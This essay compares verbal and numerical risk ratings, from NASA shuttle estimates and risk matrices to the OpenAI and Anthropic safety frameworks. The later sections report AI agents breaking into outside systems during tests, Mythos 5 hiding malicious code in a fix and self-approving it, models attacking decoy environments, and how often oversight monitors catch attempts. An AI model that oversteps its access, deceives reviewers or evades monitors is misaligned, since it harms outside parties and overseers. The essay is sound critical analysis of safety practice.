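*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from a large tournament to test whether the extra detail in a number is arbitrary and can be left out without loss, as defenders of words often argue. The paper also reports that in 1977 General Gray still regretted not insisting on figures in an earlier military project, because he thought a misreading of the word "fair", as used by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had been one of the project's key misunderstandings.

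Friedman and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts to coarser values that corresponded to common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate. If the forecasters' finer distinctions had been noise, rounding would not have reduced accuracy on average. In their summary of the study's practical lessons, the researchers recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions of uncertainty.

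Such a loss can be illustrated with the Brier score, where stating a probability of q when the true one is p adds an expected penalty of (p − q)². Suppose a forecaster rightly believes that the chance of a coup is 22 percent but reports it as "unlikely", and a reader takes that to mean 32.5 percent, the middle of the Directive 203 band. The extra penalty is 0.105², or about 0.011, which is small for one forecast but adds up over thousands.

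As with the shuttle forecasts, the Brier score understates how much is lost when the risk of a rare disaster is put into words. If a risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes "remote" and a reader takes that to mean 3 percent, the extra Brier penalty is only 0.0009. But over 135 flights, the reader would expect about four losses, while the writer expected almost none. A tournament on world politics is also limited evidence about launches. Forecasters who can tell 60 percent from 70 percent have had frequent feedback on events that often happen, while engineers trying to tell 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 20,000 get far less feedback.

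### Grids of likelihood and severity

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Assessors place each hazard in a cell, which gives its overall rating. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published a mathematical criticism of this method, which Talbot, a risk consultant, has summarised.

Cox's first complaint is that risk matrices have poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. Suppose "low" likelihood runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per mission, and "serious" damage runs from $1 million to $10 million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million then falls in the same cell as a 1 in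 1,000 chance of losing $10 million, though the expected cost is $100 for the first and $10,000 for the second.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. If a third hazard has a 1 in 900 chance of causing $1 million of damage, its likelihood is above the limit for "low", so it goes in a worse cell. But its expected cost is only about $1,100, compared with $10,000 for one in the milder cell.

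The paper *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example, which applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spills count as negligible in severity, so their overall risk rating is medium, while the large spill's is high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

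Talbot agrees with Cox that matrices need careful use, but points out that the only severity table in Cox's article is a poor example and that the article hardly covers descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would fix some errors. In the fuel example, an assessor could rate the total spilled in a week and get the order right. But no definition can remove range compression, because any band wide enough to be useful includes risks of different sizes.

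People who fill in a risk matrix can add to the problem by avoiding its extreme categories, a tendency called centering bias. If they avoid the top and bottom of a five-level scale, they are using only three levels. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, covers a review that lists this bias among the known flaws of matrices. The review examined 30 papers that recommended matrices as good practice and worked through an example.

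### Where the boundaries fall

The shuttle estimates show how much depends on where a category's limits are set. Suppose NASA had used only two words, "low" and "high", with one boundary between them. The table shows which of the disagreements recorded in the 1980s would have been visible for each of three possible boundaries.

| Disagreement | Boundary at 1 in 50 | Boundary at 1 in 5,000 | Boundary at 1 in 50,000 |
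|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: Ullian (1 in 100) and NASA officials (1 in 100,000) | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Boosters: nuclear panel (1 in 1,000) and Silveira (1 in 100,000) | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Engines: Marshall engineers (1 in 300) and management (1 in 100,000) | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Engines: Marshall engineers (1 in 300) and Rocketdyne (1 in 10,000) | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
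| Engines: Rocketdyne (1 in 10,000) and management (1 in 100,000) | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

If the boundary for "low" had been 1 in 50, everyone would have written "low", and a reader of the file would have seen complete agreement. Rocketdyne would have given the same rating as management with a boundary at 1 in 5,000, but the same rating as the engineers with one at 1 in 50,000. A three-word scale using both of these boundaries would have made all five disagreements visible.

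When each word on a scale covers a range of probabilities whose top is k times its bottom, two estimates that differ by more than a factor of k always get different words. If they differ by a smaller factor, r, the outcome depends on where the boundaries between ranges lie. If every position is equally likely, the chance that both estimates get the same word is 1 − log r / log k. Estimates that differ tenfold therefore get the same word half the time when the ranges are hundredfold, and estimates that differ threefold get the same word about 52 percent of the time when the ranges are tenfold.

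Organisations also assign different probability ranges to the same words. The paper *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists the scales of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO alongside the climate panel's. An 85 percent chance is "likely" for both EFSA and NATO, but "very likely" under Directive 203. Two assessors from different organisations could therefore agree on a probability but seem to disagree because they describe it differently. In its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, EFSA notes that the research on such scales unanimously criticises using words alone.

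A coarse scale can still be adequate for the decision at hand. If managers will fly only when the risk is below 1 in 500, two words with a boundary at 1 in 500 are enough to show every disagreement that should change their vote. The engineer who estimates 1 in 300 and the manager who estimates 1 in 100,000 would have to use different words. But a later reader who thinks the limit should have been 1 in 5,000 can't tell from the record whose estimates would have met it.

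### What words do better

A serious concern about numbers is that readers will trust them too much. Budescu and colleagues found some evidence on this in the two groups that saw numbers beside the terms. People who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges. For "very unlikely", their typical range was 12 points wide, compared with 20 in the other group. Readers' precision tended to follow the writer's, which is helpful if the evidence supports that precision and misleading if it doesn't. The experiment did not measure whether a narrow range made readers think more highly of the writer.

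Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts put a score out of ten after each verbal judgment, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff at first resisted numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think someone had measured or calculated them. Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that people got used to the scores and paid more attention to their judgments. He had promoted the change himself, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

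Numbers can also circulate without their warnings. Kent describes officials who demanded figures for things that nobody could estimate, and who threatened to ask someone less qualified if the analysts refused. Once, the analysts gave in and produced tables of how a foreign power might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built. They overprinted the tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the accompanying cautions. The word "possible", in Kent's sense, needs no separate warning because it already means that the likelihood can't be estimated.

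Budescu and colleagues also give the climate panel's reasons for preferring words. The evidence may be too ambiguous for a single value, and authors who disagree can accept the same word. The first reason applies equally to a launch or a new AI model. Wording that everyone can accept helps a panel that has to issue a joint report, but in a release record it causes the problem Kent discovered, because people can sign the same word while understanding it differently.

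People can sometimes rank two risks without being able to quantify either. If one capsule has every hazard another has, plus one more, it is more dangerous however likely each hazard is. NASA's managers made a similar comparison in 2024, when they chose a Dragon over Starliner without an updated estimate of Starliner's risk. The comparison was enough to choose between the capsules, but it would not have shown whether either was safe enough to launch.

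Writers can state such a ranking directly, as in "more dangerous than the Dragon", which conveys it more reliably than separate ratings do. In the Illinois experiment, 64 percent of readers put at least two of the terms in the wrong order when the sentences contained no numbers, and 50 percent did when numbers were included. Readers also can't tell from "low" whether an assessor has good evidence that the risk is small or has found no evidence either way. Kent meant "possible" for the second case. If a rating scale has no such word, an assessor who has no estimate must still choose a level.

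## OpenAI's low, medium, high and critical levels

OpenAI avoids part of the problem Kent found by publishing a definition of each level, so readers can look up what "High" means in cybersecurity. But the levels rate capability rather than the chance of a disaster, so later readers have to check them differently from NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000.

### Four levels in 2023

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical for each of four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself.

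| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with tasks such as translation, if at all |
| Medium | Makes skilled attackers more productive, for example by saving over half their time on key tasks |
| High | Finds valuable flaws in well-defended targets and shows how to exploit them without human help, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan |
| Critical | Does the same for flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

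OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI would give each model two ratings in each category, one before safeguards and one after. For the first, testers would try to get the most dangerous performance they could from the model, including by training versions of it for the misuse in question. For the second, they would run the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if every such rating was high or below. It could therefore release a model rated high before safeguards if the safeguards brought the rating down to medium. OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted users might be one way to do this.

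OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, included such a scorecard. OpenAI rated the model low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and medium for persuasion. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall and OpenAI could release it.

The persuasion rating only just reached medium. OpenAI rated the model's speech low. Its written arguments about politics were no more persuasive than human ones overall, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and recommends ratings, called the result "borderline medium". The word "borderline" and the 3 in 12 are more informative than the level, because a model that matched human writers in all 12 comparisons would also have been rated medium.

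### Two levels from April 2025

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in April 2025 because neither affected how it carried out its preparedness work. It kept high and critical for three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also removed persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o received its only medium rating, so that rating could not be given under the current framework.

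Under the revised rules, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical. Until it did, the rules required it to halt further development.

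OpenAI also stopped repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place to give models a second rating, an approach it now called flawed. A model that knows an answer but refuses to give it scores as if it didn't know, but a user who gets around the refusal can still get the answer. Staff now write a separate report on the safeguards. They list the ways a severe harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and assess the risk that remains. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to accept that risk.

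The definitions changed as well. The threshold for Critical in cybersecurity is now lower, because a model has to find flaws only in "many" well-defended critical systems, not in all software. The biological threshold is higher. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon was Critical, but under the 2025 definitions that ability is only High. Someone comparing a rating from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore needs both versions of the framework.

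### A level is not a likelihood

Axios read OpenAI's levels as ratings of risk before Fortune did. Its article *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) listed "the likelihood of bad actors using the model" among the things that OpenAI would score. But a model has the same capability level whether 50 vetted testers or 50 million customers can use its full abilities, even though the chance that one of them causes a disaster is very different in the two cases.

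OpenAI came closest to stating a likelihood in 2025, when it explained why each threshold matters. It said a model at High in biology would bring a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. It didn't give the present likelihood or the size of the increase.

OpenAI went further in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a second document, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union and published on 28 May. In it, the company says that it does estimate the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. But the three tiers for each danger again describe ability, and the top cybersecurity tier has almost the same wording as Critical. Any numerical estimates OpenAI has are in its internal files.

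Those files may be better than the public ratings suggest. OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Under NASA's rules, the form that managers sign should include much the same information. A later reader who had both the reasons and the conditions could check a great deal, even without a probability.

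### Cybersecurity ratings in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had treated this way. By August, OpenAI had also assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical.

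The phrase "as a precaution" gives a reader very little information about probability. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. "High" can therefore describe a model that has almost certainly crossed the threshold or one that probably hasn't. Rating models this way is sensible for choosing safeguards if unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones, but it makes the rating less informative about the model.

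"Cannot rule out" means only that the chance is not negligible. One assessor who put the chance that Astra was Critical at 3 percent and another who put it at 90 percent could both have signed the August announcement. The phrase is close in meaning to Kent's "possible", but OpenAI acted on it by pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules.

The evidence for the September rating was more concrete. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating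 system. A reader can compare these results with the definition of Critical, although it requires success against "many" systems and the detailed examples cover only a few.

On 7 August, OpenAI could have recorded the probability that further testing would show Astra to be Critical. Testing showed that it was 25 days later. On the Brier score, a forecast of 60 percent would have received a penalty of 0.16, and a forecast of 5 percent would have received 0.90. The same question comes up with every new model, so the company could measure its assessors' calibration within a few years, which it can't do with forecasts of catastrophe. Outsiders would have to judge the results, because otherwise the same staff could both make the forecast and decide whether it came true.

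These announcements contain almost no sign of internal disagreement. The August one gives a single conclusion, which "we" had reached the night before. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for a release, and employees may ask for a summary of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. But the rules don't require the company to publish dissents. Its leaders can also reject the group's advice or decide without it, and outsiders might never learn that they did. At NASA, by contrast, a technical authority who disagrees must record the disagreement on the form.

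Outside assessors who began working at OpenAI in November 2026 may uncover some of these disagreements, but their access to staff is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, complained that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. Under terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the assessors, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

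Google DeepMind's ratings are simpler. The company defines "critical capability levels" and reports whether a model has reached each one. Its evaluators also set an alert threshold below each level as an early warning. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but not the level itself. This is more informative than "cannot rule out" because it means the model's test results crossed a threshold that the evaluators had set in advance. But an assessor who is 55 percent sure that a model is below a level and one who is 95 percent sure will both record "not reached". The rating also doesn't give the probability of harm.

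### The breach of Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not among them. OpenAI had already rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity.

The High rating fits as a description of capability. High includes the ability to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and the agents had just broken into Hugging Face. The breach might mean the rating should have been Critical, which covers models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. That depends on how new the attack was and how well defended the company was, and the framework has no measure of either.

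The risk that OpenAI had accepted is much harder to find. In 2025, the company wrote that a model able to get past its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models, could compromise its ability to control every other risk. But it published no estimate of how likely this was to happen during a test. Its rules for High models required protection against misaligned models before "large-scale internal deployment", but OpenAI did not explain whether a large evaluation counted.

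To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. This testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model, and the resulting capability rating doesn't reflect that risk.

The security controls are easier to check. The 2025 framework required that High models run in isolation from other systems and that each user or program have only the access it needs (the principle of least privilege). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published five weeks after the breach, reported that the company now required stronger isolation and had reduced standing privileges. It also disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The framework did not specify how strong the isolation had to be, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI fell short of its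 own standard or met one that was too weak.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. That may be true, but the agents were running without those safeguards. The breach counts heavily against OpenAI's judgment if the risk it accepted covered everything it did with the model, but doesn't count against it if that risk covered only the released product. It is unclear from the public record which risk OpenAI meant to accept.

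A stated probability of severe harm would not have helped much either, because the breach did far less damage than OpenAI's definition requires. It would have been more useful to estimate the chance of a precursor, such as agents reaching an outside company's systems during an evaluation. If OpenAI had put this chance at 1 in 10,000 per evaluation and run 100 evaluations, the chance of at least one breach would have been about 1 percent. The breach in July would then have been strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

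After the breach, OpenAI measured something close to this. It added decoys to the hardest tasks from the evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The strength of the evidence for Astra depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, if it made no attempts in 30 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 10 percent, and with 300 tests, as high as 1 percent. The 56 percent figure would have been much more useful before July, as a warning to OpenAI that these agents needed tighter containment.

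California has since sued the company. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and a count of 80 is hard to interpret without the number of runs that ended safely. Ullian could calculate a failure rate of 1 in 25 from 121 failed rockets because he also knew how many had flown.

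### Checking the action instead of the probability

Defenders of capability levels can argue that an auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules without knowing the chance of harm. The auditor compares the test results with the level's definition, notes when the company recognised that a model had reached the level, and finds out what it did next. This matters for AI because some of the worst harms have never happened, so there are no failures to count. People can agree that a model broke into a browser even if their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100.

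A company may also find an action harder to fake than a number, because its engineers will know whether training stopped when a rule required it. Managers who want to release a model can write 1 in 2,000 if the rule allows release only below a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. NASA's managers were under similar pressure when they gave their figure of 1 in 100,000.

Astra is a good case for an auditor to examine. OpenAI's 2025 rule was to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified the necessary safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After 7 August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements but continued the rest. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. On 28 August, it restarted a large training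 run for future versions of Astra, and four days later it declared Astra Critical.

Whether this complied with the rule depends on two points. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, as OpenAI has treated it in other cases, the halt should have begun on 7 August. Work could then have continued only if the new security requirements amounted to the missing standard for Critical models. OpenAI could argue that they did, since they covered isolation, monitoring and alignment, but a critic could answer that the company wrote them in a hurry for a model it already had, after promising to update the framework first. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning that update. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described written safety arguments that should precede further training of its most advanced models, and said the company was working on a framework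 to codify such practices.

The two sides can argue this using only dates and published documents. That would be much harder with a NASA launch file in which the label "accepted risk" was not tied to any action.

However, an auditor who finds full compliance has shown only that the company did what it promised. The safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and there is no agreed test for that. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, a user who tried 10 times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's other layers of protection, including automatic filters, should stop many of those users. To decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, someone still has to judge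 how likely an attacker is to get past every layer and how much damage would follow.

The rules have since become more detailed. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Each review gives an auditor another decision to check. OpenAI had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

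Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have also proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed a threshold. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. An auditor who can't reproduce the measurement would have to rely on the company to report when a model reached a threshold.

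## Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do. Anthropic also rates the risk itself, which makes its words easier to compare with NASA's estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle. Since October 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe. It called this risk "very low" for more than nine months, then changed the rating to "low" in August 2026.

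### The rating from October 2025 to September 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for reports that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later require. They assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by distorting safety research. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and its first full risk report the same month.

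| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report, on Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | First risk report | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Update for Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | System card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
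| August 2026 | Second risk report | "low" |
| September 2026 | System cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5.5 | "low" |

Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 got practically the same rating, although Opus 4.6 was much more capable. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. This was one of four reasons for the rating, along with the model's lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any of the four could substantially increase the risk. By February, it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours, which weakened the first reason. A reader can't tell from the rating whether better evidence and safeguards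 made up the difference, or whether the risk grew but stayed within the range that Anthropic calls "very low".

The qualifying phrases don't help much. The pilot's summary uses "not completely negligible", its introduction uses "not negligible", and the blog post that announced it uses "not fully negligible". The differences probably mean nothing, since all three phrases describe the same assessment, but a reader with only words to compare may look for meaning in them.

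The April wording is more informative because Anthropic kept "very low" and added that the risk was higher than for previous models. Readers understand direct rankings like this better than separate ratings. In the same update, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

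In June, the summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June and recorded the change in a list at the front of the card. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Without the list of corrections, someone who had saved the first version might have concluded that the increase came in June.

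Anthropic also changed the event it was rating. In February, it included catastrophes that began with "more innocent mistakes" by a model in a high-stakes situation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August threat model leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. In that respect, the August "low" covers fewer kinds of harm than the February "very low", so the increase in risk may be larger than the two ratings suggest.

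### The February rating for automated research

The summary table in Anthropic's February report rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low", though some accounts give the rating as "low". The confusion may come from the sentence just after the table, where Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". That sentence covers four dangers, and the table rates three of them as some form of "very low", so Anthropic was evidently using "low" as an everyday word there, not as a point on its scale.

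Later edits may have added to the confusion, because two people could quote different texts and both call them the February report. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report and wrote in May that it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

In August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before. Compared with the February table, this is a second increase. It got much less attention than the misalignment rating, which was the lead item in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

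Anthropic did give measurements for the capability behind this danger. It tested whether its models could find the causes of problems that its own staff had solved, excluding those Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3 percent of them and Model 2, an unreleased internal model, on 62.8 percent. The company thought a score of about 85 percent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Although the score measures only capability, a reader of the next report can check how much of that gap has closed, which a rating of "low" doesn't allow.

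### The missing definitions

Anthropic appears never to have published a probability range for "very low" or "low". Mowshowitz, who went through the August report section by section, did not think a strict definition separated "very low", "low" and "medium", so he called the conclusion "kind of vibey".

Anthropic explained in the pilot that it did not believe anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". In August it again reported no consensus on a specific likelihood, this time for automated research. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but Anthropic could have recorded the disagreement by asking each assessor for an estimate and publishing the lowest and highest. If the estimates had ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, readers would have learned that the assessors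 could agree on nothing more precise than "very low".

In February, the company partly made up for this by describing two reference cases. It would consider catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not do complex technical tasks reliably and people closely reviewed their work, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. Outsiders can partly observe these conditions. By August, an AI model was reviewing code changes at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz inferred that people no longer did most of the company's internal code reviews. If he is right, the company had moved some way from the first case towards the second.

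Anthropic did publish probabilities for one danger in August, the development of a new biological or chemical weapon by a well-resourced group. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that each such group would try at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz also relays overall figures of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, and Anthropic considered the second to be on the high side. The overall figures are ten times the two products, so Anthropic may have assumed about ten groups.

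The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, which is far too wide to show whether the danger deserves much attention. But Mowshowitz could dispute specific numbers. He thought that large states would try much more often than 1 to 10 percent of the time if they expected to succeed, found the chance of use "crazy low", and asked how many attempts each group could make. He also asked why the chance of success didn't depend on how much help AI gave. That question matters for the rating because the probability of a weapons catastrophe from all causes doesn't measure how much of that risk Anthropic's models add.

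### How Anthropic reached "low" in August

The August report is 186 pages long and presents Anthropic's case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. It defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour after allowing for safeguards. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000 expected deaths.

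Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. It has reason to think that the first kind, known misalignment, exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

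Adding the three products gives the total. Anthropic describes the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Severe by definition, with no separate rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with chance, as low | "Likely" |

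Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity, true by definition, but doubts that it is useful because he doesn't know how anyone would measure the factors. Multiplying verbal ratings has another drawback. Suppose that two readers' interpretations of each factor differ tenfold.

| Factor (illustrative values) | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the misalignment occurs | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
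| Chance that it leads to a catastrophe | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Share left unmitigated | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| Product | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The products differ by a factor of a thousand, although both readers accept every word of the argument. Not all readers would differ this much. If each reader's three interpretations were independent and spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) across these tenfold ranges, two-thirds of readers would get a product in the middle tenfold part of the thousandfold range. But someone who reads one word cautiously will probably read the others cautiously too, so more readers would get products near the ends of the range.

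On the intelligence agencies' scale in Directive 203, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. A 5 percent chance of severe pervasive misalignment would alarm most people even if half of the harm were mitigated. Safeguards that are "likely" to work would reduce the risk only by a factor of between two and five. Anthropic presumably means a much smaller chance by "very unlikely" and perhaps much better safeguards by "likely", but a reader has to work backwards from the final rating to guess this.

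The factors also depend on one another. In Claim 1, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. A model that could hide its reasoning would be more likely to have undetected misalignment, and the safeguards would be less likely to stop it. Multiplying the factors as if they were independent would therefore understate the risk, much as NASA's analysts understated the shuttle's risk when they left out interactions between parts.

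Much of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from the models' written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Evaluators can trust this text more if training never rewards or penalises it, because otherwise a model may learn to write reasoning that earns a high score. Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly used the reasoning in reward calculations in an estimated 0.2 percent of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. The company believes the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. A critic can use these percentages to see where the argument is weak and how much the problem differs between models, but can't convert them into a probability of catastrophe.

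Anthropic could also have put rough numbers on parts of Claim 5, which covers mitigation. One of its arguments is that a model would have to attempt a harmful action several times, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. One automated monitor examines 25 percent of the potentially consequential actions by Anthropic's most common coding agents. A second stage removes false alarms, but in two test cases it also discarded most of the genuine ones. If this stage discards half of the genuine alarms and the monitor makes no other errors, each attempt has a 12.5 percent chance of being caught. The estimate then depends heavily on how many attempts a model would need, since one that tried 20 times would have a 93 percent chance of being caught at least once, but one that tried once would usually escape detection. Another monitor covers more of the traffic, so the real chance of catching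 a model should be higher. The estimate also assumes that staff would recognise a flagged attempt as dangerous. Mowshowitz doubts that such an attempt would stand out from the misbehaviour that the company already detects and tolerates.

### The incidents behind the change

The rating changed because of evidence from outside this argument. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises two sets of incidents. On 30 July, the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake in another company's test environment gave the models internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised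 actions online during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In the most serious episode, an agent submitted a real bug fix with malicious code hidden in it to an open-source software project, then used a second account to approve the change.

The August report covers events up to 15 July. Both disclosures came after that date, but Anthropic took them into account. If it had applied the cut-off strictly, the rating might have stayed at "very low" until the next report.

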